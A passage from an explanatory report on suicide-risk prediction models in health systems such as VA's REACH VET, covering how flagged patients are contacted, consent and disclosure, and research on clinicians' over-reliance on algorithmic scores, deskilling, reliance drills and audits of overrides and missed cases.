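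Focus groups at Massachusetts General Hospital reached similar conclusions. Bentley and colleagues showed 40 clinicians, most of them from psychiatry and primary care, a mock-up with a fictional patient's score, strongest predictors and 90-day risk. Clinicians in all ten groups wanted to see the predictors. In nine groups they also wanted to see how the score had changed over time, and in six they wanted the display to separate long-standing factors from changing ones.

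Those two additions would be especially useful to a reviewer. Ruth's score was about 1.5% before her emergency visit six weeks ago and is now 5.2%, so something has happened recently. If Marcus's score has barely moved in a year and depends mostly on an old attempt, the reviewer can focus on whether his current care is adequate. There was less agreement on whether the tool should recommend interventions. Clinicians in four groups wanted it to, while some in three groups opposed this.

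Bentley and colleagues and Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians may mistake the features behind a score for causes of the patient's risk. According to the 2018 overview from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the predictors in VA's first REACH VET model included arthritis, living in the West, the number of days of outpatient care 23 months earlier, and statin prescriptions, which no clinician would start or stop to prevent suicide.

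Some features reflect the response to a problem. Doctors prescribe certain drugs to people in distress, so a new prescription can raise a score even if the drug is helping. A penalised regression may also drop one of two features that carry nearly the same information, so a factor missing from the explanation may still matter to the patient.

Without her benzodiazepine prescription, Ruth's score would be 2.9% and the algorithm would not flag her, but she would be no safer. Stopping the drug suddenly could even be dangerous.

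An explanation is more useful for checking the data and deciding what to ask about. Ruth's emergency visit is worth raising because she can explain what led to it. Treatment should then address what she describes and what research has linked to suicide, for which Brown and colleagues give hopelessness and social connection as examples. (Whether explanations also keep clinicians from relying too much on a score is a separate question, which the section on over-reliance takes up.)

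Clinicians also need to know what to do once they understand a flag. In the survey, 91% said they would make a safety plan, which good evidence supports. But 21% said they would ask the patient to sign a "no-suicide contract", a promise not to attempt suicide. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that such contracts work, and cite research linking them to more self-harm.

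## Contacting the patient

The reviewer has decided that Ruth should get a call today. The caller still has to decide how to open the conversation, how much to tell her about the flag and what to do if she doesn't pick up.

### What the call consists of

At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the veteran's own mental health or primary care provider normally makes the call. According to VA's 2018 overview, the provider explains REACH VET, tells the veteran that they may benefit from more care, asks about current symptoms and stresses, and discusses changes to treatment if there is a clinical reason for them. The provider can offer a safety plan, a referral for therapy, help with coping skills or regular supportive messages, which VA calls caring communications.

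VA stresses that this outreach is voluntary, according to Nextgov. A veteran can turn down any of the offers or hang up. But neither the 2018 overview nor the 2023 guide to the note template describes a step where veterans can agree to or opt out of having the model score their records.

In MDedge's *How AI is helping prevent suicide in veterans*, Matthew Miller of VA says that reactions to the call range from thanks to "What are you talking about? Leave me alone!" Dan Miller, an unrelated veteran who came close to suicide in 2014, says in the same article that he believes a call would have helped because he felt he had no one to turn to. He may well be right, but REACH VET might never have flagged him, because it scores only recent VA patients and the article mentions only one VA consultation, in 2010. He stopped going because he didn't like being told what to do, and callers might bear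 that reaction in mind.

### When nobody answers

The Department of Veterans Affairs' note template has entries for failed attempts to reach a veteran, but the department's 2023 guide sets no number of attempts after which the provider can stop.

Patients interviewed for *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* suggested that if someone doesn't answer the phone, the health system should send an email, and if that fails, a letter inviting the patient to call and report how they are doing. This sequence is sensible for most flags but too slow for Ruth, whose caller should try again the same day. A voicemail should give only a name and a number, since someone else in the household may listen to it.

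An unanswered call is weak evidence of danger. One HealthPartners case manager estimated reaching about half the people on the list, so asking the police to check on everyone who didn't answer could have sent officers to the other half. Staff need a further reason to call the police, such as a worrying message from the patient or a relative.

### When a call becomes an emergency

Once a clinician reaches the patient, the response depends on the patient's answers. GAO describes the guideline VA clinicians follow when a veteran screens positive for suicide risk. Acute risk is high if the veteran intends to die and can't stay safe without outside help, which typically means hospital admission. It is intermediate if the veteran has thoughts of suicide but can stay safe, which usually allows outpatient care with frequent contact and a safety plan. It is low if the veteran has no current intent,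 plan or preparation, and primary care can manage the veteran.

The model's score plays no part in these definitions. A veteran in the top 0.1% who screens negative continues with routine care.

If a patient says on the phone that they can't stay safe, the caller should keep them talking while a colleague sends help. The caller therefore needs to ask early in the call where the patient is, although a patient who has had police come to their door before may guess why.

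### What veterans thought of three scripts

VA's guidance on mentioning the flag has been inconsistent. In slides from May 2017, the Veterans Health Administration advised staff to emphasise that flagged patients had "complex care needs". GAO reported in 2022 that the provider must tell the veteran about their increased statistical risk, and the 2023 template has a ready-made line for recording this. VA staff who worked on the programme have described disclosure as a recommendation that providers can set aside for a clinical reason.

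Early on, few providers seem to have told veterans they had been flagged. At one large VA health system, the model flagged 313 veterans and providers reached out to 207 of them, but recorded telling only 22 about their statistical risk. Some providers may have told the veteran without writing it down. Others may not have known how to explain the score, or may have thought that hearing about it would do harm.

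To test how patients might react, VA researchers in Seattle gave 102 veterans in a psychiatric inpatient unit three written versions of a provider's opening words. Eighty-five of the veterans chose a favourite.

| Script | How it introduced the flag | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VA script | Risk factors in the record show an elevated risk of hospitalisation and of death from illness or suicide | 25 (29%) |
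| More statistical | A routine screening picked out the veteran, but in most cases the result doesn't apply to the person | 24 (28%) |
| More collaborative | The caller names the risk factors, invites questions and asks for the veteran's own ideas | 36 (42%) |

The differences in preference could be due to chance, but the veterans understood the collaborative script better than the statistical one. More detail about false positives therefore doesn't necessarily make a flag clearer. Some who chose the statistical script found it less alarming. One who chose the collaborative script liked that "it puts it in the hands of the vet."

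The researchers then asked the veterans to imagine having this conversation with their own clinician, using their favourite script. Seven of 90 expected to feel hopeless afterwards, while 78% did not. About 9% thought the call would not respect their privacy, and another 26% were neutral. The most common worry, shared by 17%, was that the provider would be "just doing their job" without any real interest. Most of the veterans' advice to clinicians was to be patient, sincere and respectful. One veteran suggested keeping appointments free that week for anyone who got a call, because the news would be frightening.

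These answers probably understate bad reactions. The veterans were already in treatment, and they were judging an imagined call that used the script they liked best. All three scripts disclosed the flag, so the survey can't show whether patients would rather not know.

### What patients at Kaiser Permanente and HealthPartners said

*Patient expectations* provides evidence about real contact from 2020 interviews with 20 patients from each of the pilots at Kaiser Permanente Washington and HealthPartners. Researchers also asked 22 patients at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, which had no model in use, how they would want one to work.

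Of the 62 patients, 42 liked the idea at first, 12 were ambivalent and eight were against it. Some assumed that health systems already used records in this way, and many saw no difference between predicting suicide and predicting heart disease. They understood the model's limits fairly well. They expected it to use diagnoses and medication, but doubted that it could capture years of chronic pain or a family history of suicide.

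The patients in the two pilots were mostly untroubled by the conversations. In Washington, 16 of 20 usually filled in depression questionnaires at visits and expected questions about suicide. At HealthPartners, at least 14 of 20 already knew the case manager who called. Very few patients felt anxious about the discussion, and none thought it had harmed the relationship. One patient, just out of hospital, found the call supportive but not especially helpful.

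Fifty of the 62 patients found outreach acceptable. Patients strongly preferred to hear from a therapist or counsellor they already knew, though a minority would accept their primary care clinician if the relationship was strong. Above all, patients wanted someone trained to talk about suicide, and one in Washington had met clinicians who clearly lacked that training. Some patients preferred email because it gave them time to think before replying.

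VA has a veteran's mental health provider make the call, which fits these preferences well. This works less well for veterans without one, who may hear from a primary care provider with little training in these conversations.

The interviews have two large gaps. Neither pilot told patients about the model, so patients were reacting calmly to a conversation about suicide, not to learning that a model had flagged them. HealthPartners patients were also eligible for the study only after they had completed a phone appointment with a case manager. This excluded anyone who hung up or never answered, the people most likely to have resented the call.

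### Harms that patients fear and harms that researchers have found

In the table below, the figures out of 62 come from *Patient expectations* and the others from the Seattle survey.

| Possible harm | How many feared it | What happened after contact |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, hopelessness or suicidal thoughts | 13 of 62 patients; 7 of 90 veterans | Very few patients felt anxious, and none reported worse mental health |
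| Lost trust in the clinician | 17% of veterans expected a provider with no real interest | No patient reported damage, but none knew of the flag from their clinician |
| Disclosure to others | Several patients raised it, with no exact count | Neither study measured it |
| Police visits or forced treatment | 13 of 62 patients | Neither study counted them |

Of the 62 patients, 13 feared distress and 13 feared coercion. One patient raised both fears, so 25 patients (40%) raised at least one. Those who mentioned distress did so without the interviewer suggesting it.

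There is little evidence that asking patients about suicide gives them the idea. *Patient expectations* cites a review which found that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. But that review was about asking, and being told that an algorithm has flagged them may feel different to patients.

Patients also worried about who else would see the flag. One who had tried to get life insurance feared that companies would use such information to refuse people. *Patient expectations* also cites earlier research with 1,357 health plan members, in which people wanted only trusted clinicians to see the score. A "high risk" label can also mislead staff. Pruitt, a researcher quoted in Relias Media's *When Machine Learning Tools Are Used to Predict Suicide Risk*, argues that clinicians must explain to everyone with access what the label means and how to use it.

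Some of the patients feared coercion because they had been through an involuntary psychiatric admission or a police welfare check. One said that news of a flag would "strike fear in me" and immediately make them wonder whether staff were going to hold them. These admissions and checks happened before the pilots, so they show that coercion occurs in mental health care, but not that flags cause it. *Suicide risk assessments* (2023), an ethical critique, argues that strong paternalistic interventions, which override people's choices for their own good, are more common than the profession acknowledges.

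The best evidence on admissions comes from the 2021 evaluation of REACH VET, in which McCarthy and colleagues found that the programme was associated with fewer inpatient mental health admissions. Flags therefore don't seem to increase admissions overall, although a small number of unwanted admissions could have occurred despite the fall in the total.

### Consent and liberty

McKernan, Clayton and Walsh of Vanderbilt (2018), in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, begin with the most extreme response to a flag, involuntary hospitalization, where saving a life conflicts directly with the patient's liberty. They want health systems to tell patients that a model analyzes their records, including sensitive ones such as psychiatry notes, and that it can be wrong. They argue that patients who can make their own decisions should have the right to opt out, even if this makes the system more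 complicated to run. They also want health systems to renew consent each year, because the technology changes faster than consent forms are updated.

McKernan and colleagues also ask whether a prediction alone could justify acting without the patient's consent. Clinicians may break confidentiality to protect a patient in imminent danger, and on some definitions danger is imminent when suicide is foreseeable. A reliable enough model might meet that definition. In 2018 McKernan and colleagues could cite models whose flags were correct more than 80% of the time, though they warned that these results came from case–control studies and might not hold up. The results did not hold up in the 2021 test of Vanderbilt's model, where only 0.45% of flags were correct in settings without universal screening. Forcing treatment on people because of such a flag would be a mistake more than 99 times in 100.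 A score like this can justify offering help, but clinicians need evidence from the patient before they use coercion.

Consent to the scoring itself is harder to settle. In The Hastings Center's *Ethical Considerations for Using AI to Predict Suicide Risk*, Faith Wershba compares undisclosed screening to a doctor who takes blood for routine tests and, without asking, also checks it for a gene linked to breast cancer. A patient who then learns she carries the gene may be distressed and stop trusting the doctor. A suicide flag is much weaker evidence than a gene test, but hearing about it is a similar surprise. Wershba notes that an opt-in system would miss people at risk who don't sign up. An opt-out system would reach more of them, but it is fair only if patients know about it, and many don't fully understand the forms they sign.

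Asking patients for consent can also raise the subject of suicide before they have agreed to discuss it, which is partly why the ethics board waived consent for the Vanderbilt trial. A health system could avoid singling anyone out by telling every patient at registration that it uses models to look for several health risks, including suicide, and explaining how to opt out.

An opt-out would exclude some of the people the model is meant to find. Many of the reluctant patients in *Patient expectations* had bad experiences of mental health care, and a history of psychiatric admissions tends to raise a patient's risk score. But patients who can't opt out can still protect themselves by telling their clinicians less, which would make both the model and their care worse. One HealthPartners patient predicted that people would hold back for fear of being hospitalised.

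Letting patients opt out would probably still leave many on the list of those flagged. *Acceptability of linking individual credit, financial, and public records data* describes a survey about a more intrusive proposal to add financial and court records to health systems' suicide models. Most respondents supported it if there were protections for privacy and autonomy, and people with experience of mental health problems or suicide were more willing than others.

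### Whether a call is a small intrusion

Defenders of outreach can reply that these concerns exaggerate the significance of a phone call, because the caller offers help, the patient can refuse, and the conversation may last ten minutes.

That reply has to be valid for patients who were never going to attempt suicide, because they get most of the calls. About 52 of every 1,000 flagged VA patients will attempt suicide or die by it within 30 days, at the rate Harris and colleagues found. Some of the other 948 will do so later, so the share who never will is below 95%. Even if that share were only 70%, most of the calls would go to people who didn't need them to prevent an attempt.

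If outreach prevents a tenth of the events within 30 days, 1,000 calls prevent about five. If 8% of the 948 patients who would not have had an event feel hopeless after the call, as in the Seattle survey, that is about 75 people. Outreach still seems worthwhile if the feeling soon passes, especially as many flagged patients have other problems that a call can help with.

Police visits and forced admissions change the calculation. If 1% of the 948 had a police visit or forced admission, that would be nine or ten people, or nearly two for every event prevented. The reply is therefore sound for the call itself, but only if calls very rarely lead to force. A health system that runs such a programme should count how often this happens.

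Tucker, Tackett and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and Practical Considerations in the Use of a Predictive Model*, apply utilitarian, Kantian and personal-rights ethics to these programmes. A utilitarian can accept 75 bad afternoons to prevent five suicide attempts or deaths. On a rights-based view, the benefits to the other 999 patients don't cancel the claim of a patient who has asked the clinic not to call. Staff can usually respect that claim with little effort, by writing instead or by asking the patient's therapist to raise the subject.

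### Two ways to open the call

The nurse could call Ruth without mentioning the algorithm:

> Hello Ruth, it's Anna, the nurse from your clinic. I saw in your notes that your sister died. I'm so sorry. I wanted to ask how you're doing and whether we can help. Is this a good time?

Or the nurse could disclose it at once:

> Hello Ruth, it's Anna, the nurse from your clinic. Are you somewhere private? We use a computer program that checks patients' records for signs that someone may be at higher risk of suicide, and it picked out yours. Most people it picks out don't go on to attempt suicide. I can't tell from it how you feel, so I'd like to ask you. You're free to say no.

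The first version is true and kinder to someone who is grieving, but it leaves out why Anna was reading the notes. It also delays the subject of suicide by only a few minutes, until the C-SSRS questions. If Ruth asks why the clinic called today and gets a vague answer, or later finds the flag in her record, she could reasonably feel that Anna misled her.

The second version gives Ruth the reason, and its reassurance is accurate, since about 95% of patients with her score won't attempt suicide in the next 90 days. But Ruth may hear the word "suicide" and little else. She might also start guarding her answers before Anna has had a chance to show concern.

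Neither patient study compared the two approaches. The veterans in Seattle read only scripts that disclosed the flag, and the Kaiser and HealthPartners patients had only conversations that didn't. Until someone compares them, it is probably best to begin with the first version and explain the flag before the structured questions, so that Ruth knows why Anna is asking. If Ruth is crying when she answers, the explanation can wait until the end of the call, but Anna should never deny the flag.

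## Guarding against over-reliance on the model

Anna found the note about Ruth's sister because she read the record properly. Reading that carefully is harder after hundreds of flags, because most need no urgent action, each takes about 15 minutes to check, and the reviewer seldom learns whether the checking made any difference.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on how people work with automated systems. People became complacent when they had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable and when they are at the end of a shift. A nurse who reviews flags between other tasks late in the afternoon may be working under all of these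 conditions.

Suppose one flag in 100 comes from an error in the record. A nurse who spends 15 minutes checking each flag works 25 hours to find one such error. A nurse who skips the check and sends every flagged patient to the call list will usually make the same decision as one who checks. The patient flagged in error gets an unnecessary call, but nobody reports it as a mistake, so the nurse who skips checks gets no feedback that would prompt more care.

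The same experience can also teach a clinician to ignore flags. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse, which false alarms often cause. Which of the two develops probably depends on which takes less effort. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and they corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. VA expects a call after a first flag, so the easy mistake at that point is to make a pointless call, while after a repeat flag it is to do nothing.

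### Wrong flags, missing flags and empty forms

A flag is wrong when the data behind it are wrong or describe a situation that has ended. It isn't wrong just because the patient never attempts suicide, because the score already allows for the roughly 95% of patients with Ruth's score who won't. A reviewer who approves a wrong flag makes what researchers call an error of commission. For outreach, this is usually the least harmful failure, since the patient gets a call they didn't need. It does more harm if the false history shapes the conversation, or if a clinician treats the flag as evidence for a forced admission.

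Taking the absence of a flag as reassurance is more dangerous. Dana had almost no record, so the model gave her a low score, and a receptionist who looked her up after her brother's call might have been reassured. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. A suicide model gives that impression about everyone it doesn't flag, which is nearly everyone. Yet *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a systematic review, found that such algorithms had classified as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm.

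The weight that a missing flag deserves is easy to work out:

odds after = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (share of patients without the event who are unflagged)

The VA's list includes 14.5% of the patients who attempt suicide or die by it within 30 days, and it does not flag about 99.9% of the others. Suppose a clinician has listened to a patient and puts the risk at 10%. If what she heard is independent of the data the model used, the lack of a flag should lower her estimate to 8.7%, which is too small a change to affect what she does.

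A second reader won't necessarily catch what the model misses, either. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* compared the language model GPT-4 with clinicians who read telehealth patients' short statements of why they were seeking help. Where GPT-4 found no explicit sign of risk, the clinicians identified only 22% of the patients who had suicidal thoughts with a plan at intake, and 17% of those who reported them later. The danger wasn't in the text, so somebody had to ask the patient about it.

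Providers can also complete the form without thinking about the case, which differs from over-reliance because it requires no trust in the model. A provider who considers the flags useless can still tick the entry saying that they have re-evaluated the veteran's care, and the next clinician then reads that entry as evidence that a colleague considered the case. The Vanderbilt trial had a mild version of this problem, since clinicians documented only about half of the assessments they had agreed to do. Training staff to be sceptical of algorithms would not help with this, but asking them for one specific fact from the record, with its date, might.

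### What wrong advice does to clinicians

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

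| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could have reached the right answer from the image, but even the very experienced ones missed it more than half the time. The study measured their response to supposed AI advice under test conditions, so the drop may not be the same size in ordinary practice.

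Numerical risk estimates, which are closer to a suicide flag, can mislead in the same way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in radiology saw breast imaging cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk. They chose the right management in 126 of 150 assessments (84%) when the estimates were sound, and in 101 of 150 (67%) when the estimates were deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell sharply among early trainees but held steady among advanced ones.

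Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the answers for half the physicians, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

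A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 physicians trained to use AI, who again had six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and beside each recommendation a traffic light and an accuracy rating, which the researchers derived from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be anything from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The physicians got both aids together, so the trial can't show whether the benchmark accuracy or the traffic light raised their scores. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it showed them which answers to check.

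A suicide flag could include a similar signal. If Ruth's score depended heavily on a suicide attempt that was coded in her record but not mentioned in any clinician's note, the display could mark that entry as doubtful. The nurse would then know to spend the first two minutes on that entry.

### When an explanation helps

Clinicians say they want to know why the model flagged a patient, but an early trial suggests that explanations may do little to stop them from following bad flags. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Compared with no advice, advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to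 chance.

In the closest psychiatric experiment, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant, with or without a model's recommendation. The recommendations did not significantly improve their choices overall. Wrong recommendations worsened choices most when they came with a brief, easily understood explanation.

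*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports better results. Seeing the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians correct the model's errors. Physicians who got only an answer or a list of possible diagnoses did about as well as those with no advice.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that could explain the split. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the model's output is easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation that only sounds reasonable gives the reader another reason to agree. A nurse can confirm Ruth's "suicide attempt eight months ago" in a minute by opening the emergency department note. "Days of outpatient care 23 months ago", one of the predictors in VA's first model, may be accurate but gives the nurse no way to judge whether the flag makes sense. So a list of predictors is likely to protect against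 wrong flags only if each item links to the entry it came from. Even then, it protects against errors in the data but can't reveal a bereavement that was never in the model's data.

### How far this applies to suicide flags

No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians follow incorrect suicide-risk flags. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns about automation bias in psychological practice, but as evidence it cites a trial of physicians making diagnoses.

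The closest available evidence conflicts. Brown and colleagues asked clinicians what they would do on the basis of a flag and its explanation "alone". 76% would counsel the patient about safety at home, 16% would encourage time off work and 13% would encourage an application for disability benefits. The last two are substantial interventions to base on a score. But mental health clinicians at Kaiser Permanente Washington seldom did an interview when a real flag was the only prompt. This suggests that clinicians ignoring flags is a bigger problem than clinicians following them too readily, at least in a clinic where the flag is easy to miss.

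*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that most research on automation bias concerns tasks whose answer someone could in principle know now, such as a diagnosis. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes, appears mainly when the task is to predict what people will do. Assessing suicide risk is a task of this kind, and most of the flags look mistaken, so clinicians may be more likely to dismiss them than to over-rely on them.

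But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) complicates that division. It found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and most of the studies with bias involved predictions. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job.

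We therefore shouldn't apply the percentages from mammography to suicide prevention. The mechanism is more likely to transfer, because people rely on a tool when it is hard to check, and few things are harder to check than a 90-day suicide risk. The experiments also provide little evidence about the failure that matters most here, which is trusting the model when it doesn't flag a patient at risk. Almost all of them tested bad advice, and hardly any tested what people do when a tool gives no alert.

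### Losing the habit of asking

Clinicians who get used to prompts may perform worse without them. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before.

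The study was observational. *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill, because other factors might have influenced the findings.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before the AI was introduced, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest loss, and six of the 13 individually got worse.

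Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. Budzyń's doctors did some procedures with AI and others without it during the same months, so they may have been waiting for a prompt even when the AI was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. If that is right, the effect is more like a habit than a lost ability, and it fades once doctors stop using the tool.

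Suicide flags resemble the Polish arrangement because clinicians see flagged and unflagged patients on the same day and will continue to. Clinicians could lose the modest but important skill of asking about suicide when nothing on the screen suggests it. A health system can check for this loss by counting how often clinicians ask unflagged patients about suicide, starting well before the flags go live.

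### People who overrode a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from public records. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

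For months, a software fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done in 11,802 cases.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They also noticed danger that the tool had understated. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, a displayed score more than 12 points too low made little difference to how likely they were to investigate it.

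That is a good record, especially for omissions, but workers still followed more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, as a score below 18 doesn't mean that a child is safe. The data also don't show that anyone spotted an error, because a worker who had listened to an alarming call and barely glanced at the score would produce the same pattern. Workers weren't ignoring the tool entirely, though, as they investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label before its launch and 71% of such cases afterwards.

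Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is much more pessimistic in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argues that rules requiring a person to oversee an algorithm rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do it. He thinks the evidence suggests they mostly can't. If so, these rules do harm, because they make a faulty tool look acceptable and let the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the tool.

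Both accounts can be true, because Allegheny's workers had advantages that many overseers lack. They heard the call, which the model did not use. They could look up the original records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The typical overseers Green describes are in a worse position. "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule," he says in an article by Hindi (2025) for the University of Michigan, with many cases to review.

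Calling every reviewer a "human in the loop" hides differences in how well they know the patient and how much time they have. A VA provider who knows the veteran and has an hour is in a position similar to the one in Allegheny, while a nurse with a list of 40 names and their scores is closer to what Green describes.

Green's argument applies most strongly to patients the model misses, because they never reach a reviewer and Carey's assurance to Congress doesn't cover them. In Allegheny, every case began with a phone call, and the worker had to decide on it regardless of the score. The equivalent for suicide prevention is a way for patients to come to a clinician's attention without the model.

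### Judging the patient before seeing the score

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI recommendation if they must first commit to their own decision. This reduces the effect of bad advice but does not eliminate it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answer. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students).

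During a visit, this is simple to arrange by showing the score only after the clinician has rated the patient's risk. It is harder when a nurse works from a list of flagged patients, because the list itself reveals that the model flagged them. One solution is to mix in a few unflagged patients and hide the scores until the nurse has recorded a judgement. Adding five records to an average VA facility's monthly list of 45 would take 75 minutes of extra reading. It would also give five unflagged patients a review they would not otherwise have had, and finding danger in one of them would justify the time.

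Recording the nurse's first judgement also lets a supervisor check whether her rating moves towards the score every time she sees it. If it does, the supervisor can ask whether the nurse is learning from the model or just deferring to its score. Her first judgement isn't necessarily better, though. In the Mass General Brigham study, clinicians' ratings in the emergency department were only slightly better than chance.

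### Planting wrong flags

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people with deliberate mistakes, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. The organisation decides what kind of error to plant, weighs the risk, runs the drill, checks that nobody came to harm, and helps the people who missed the error, beginning with a simple warning. The paper reports no trial of whether the drills make people more careful.

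Drills are needed because ordinary statistics can't show whether a reviewer is checking the model's flags against the records. Two invented reviewers, Priya and Joel, each handle 500 flags a year, and five of each reviewer's flags are wrong. Priya finds those five and rejects them. Joel hardly opens the records, but rejects five patients whose names he recognises and believes to be fine. Both have agreed with 99% of their flags. As a drill, their manager then adds 20 wrong flags to each list over the year, using invented patients whose notes plainly contradict the coded history.

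| | Priya | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Real flags reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Real flags approved | 495 (99%) | 495 (99%) |
| Planted wrong flags rejected | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Planting more errors makes it easier to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose careful reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and careless ones catch 20%. With five planted errors, if reviewers must catch at least three to pass, about 6% of careful reviewers would fail and 6% of careless ones would pass. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of ten, both rates would be below 1%.

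VA couldn't test individuals this way, because each provider sees only a few of a facility's 45 monthly flags. It could still test whether a facility's process catches errors. If most providers miss them, the process is probably at fault, and Hunter and colleagues suggest redesigning the work before blaming the staff.

Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make staff anxious about being tricked, or lead them to overcorrect and reject good advice. For suicide flags, overcorrection is by far the worse mistake, because a reviewer who has been caught approving a wrong flag might start turning down patients who need a call. A programme that plants wrong flags should therefore also plant correct ones that look weak at first, and unflagged records that contain an alarming note. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when, and the system must stop any planted case before it leads to a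 call or takes time from a patient in crisis.

### Auditing overrides and deaths without a flag

An audit of overrides checks whether reviewers are declining outreach for the right patients. Suppose they decline to contact 400 flagged patients in a year. At the average risk of VA's flagged group, about 21 of those patients would attempt suicide or die by it within 30 days. If the actual number is eight, the reviewers have probably chosen well. If it is 20, they have done little better than chance. The comparison is rough, because reviewers often decline a call when a patient is already in intensive treatment, and such patients may start from a higher risk. Reading a sample of the decisions helps to show whether the reviewers had good reasons or were lucky.

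Deaths and known attempts outside the flagged group need a separate review. Levis and colleagues did this statistically for VA. Local reviewers can check what a statistical analysis can't, such as whether the patient saw anyone in the last month, whether that clinician asked about suicide, whether any note would have alarmed a reader, and whether anyone wrote that the patient had no flag. Reviewers who know that a patient died will find warning signs in almost any record, so it is fairer to mix in records of similar patients who survived and not tell reviewers which patients died.

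An audit can find missed cases only among the patients it examines. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot called Sona that alerts clinicians to suicidal thoughts. Clinicians reviewed the conversations of users who had reported such thoughts on item 9 or had set off an alert, and found none that should have produced an alert but didn't. This review left out users who did neither. A second check in the study is more convincing because it used independent classification, which identified 58 conversations containing active suicidal thoughts. All 58 had produced an alert. An audit of a suicide model should also identify cases independently, beginning with deaths and attempts from every source the health system can obtain, including death records and other hospitals.

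### Limiting the work and keeping other routes open

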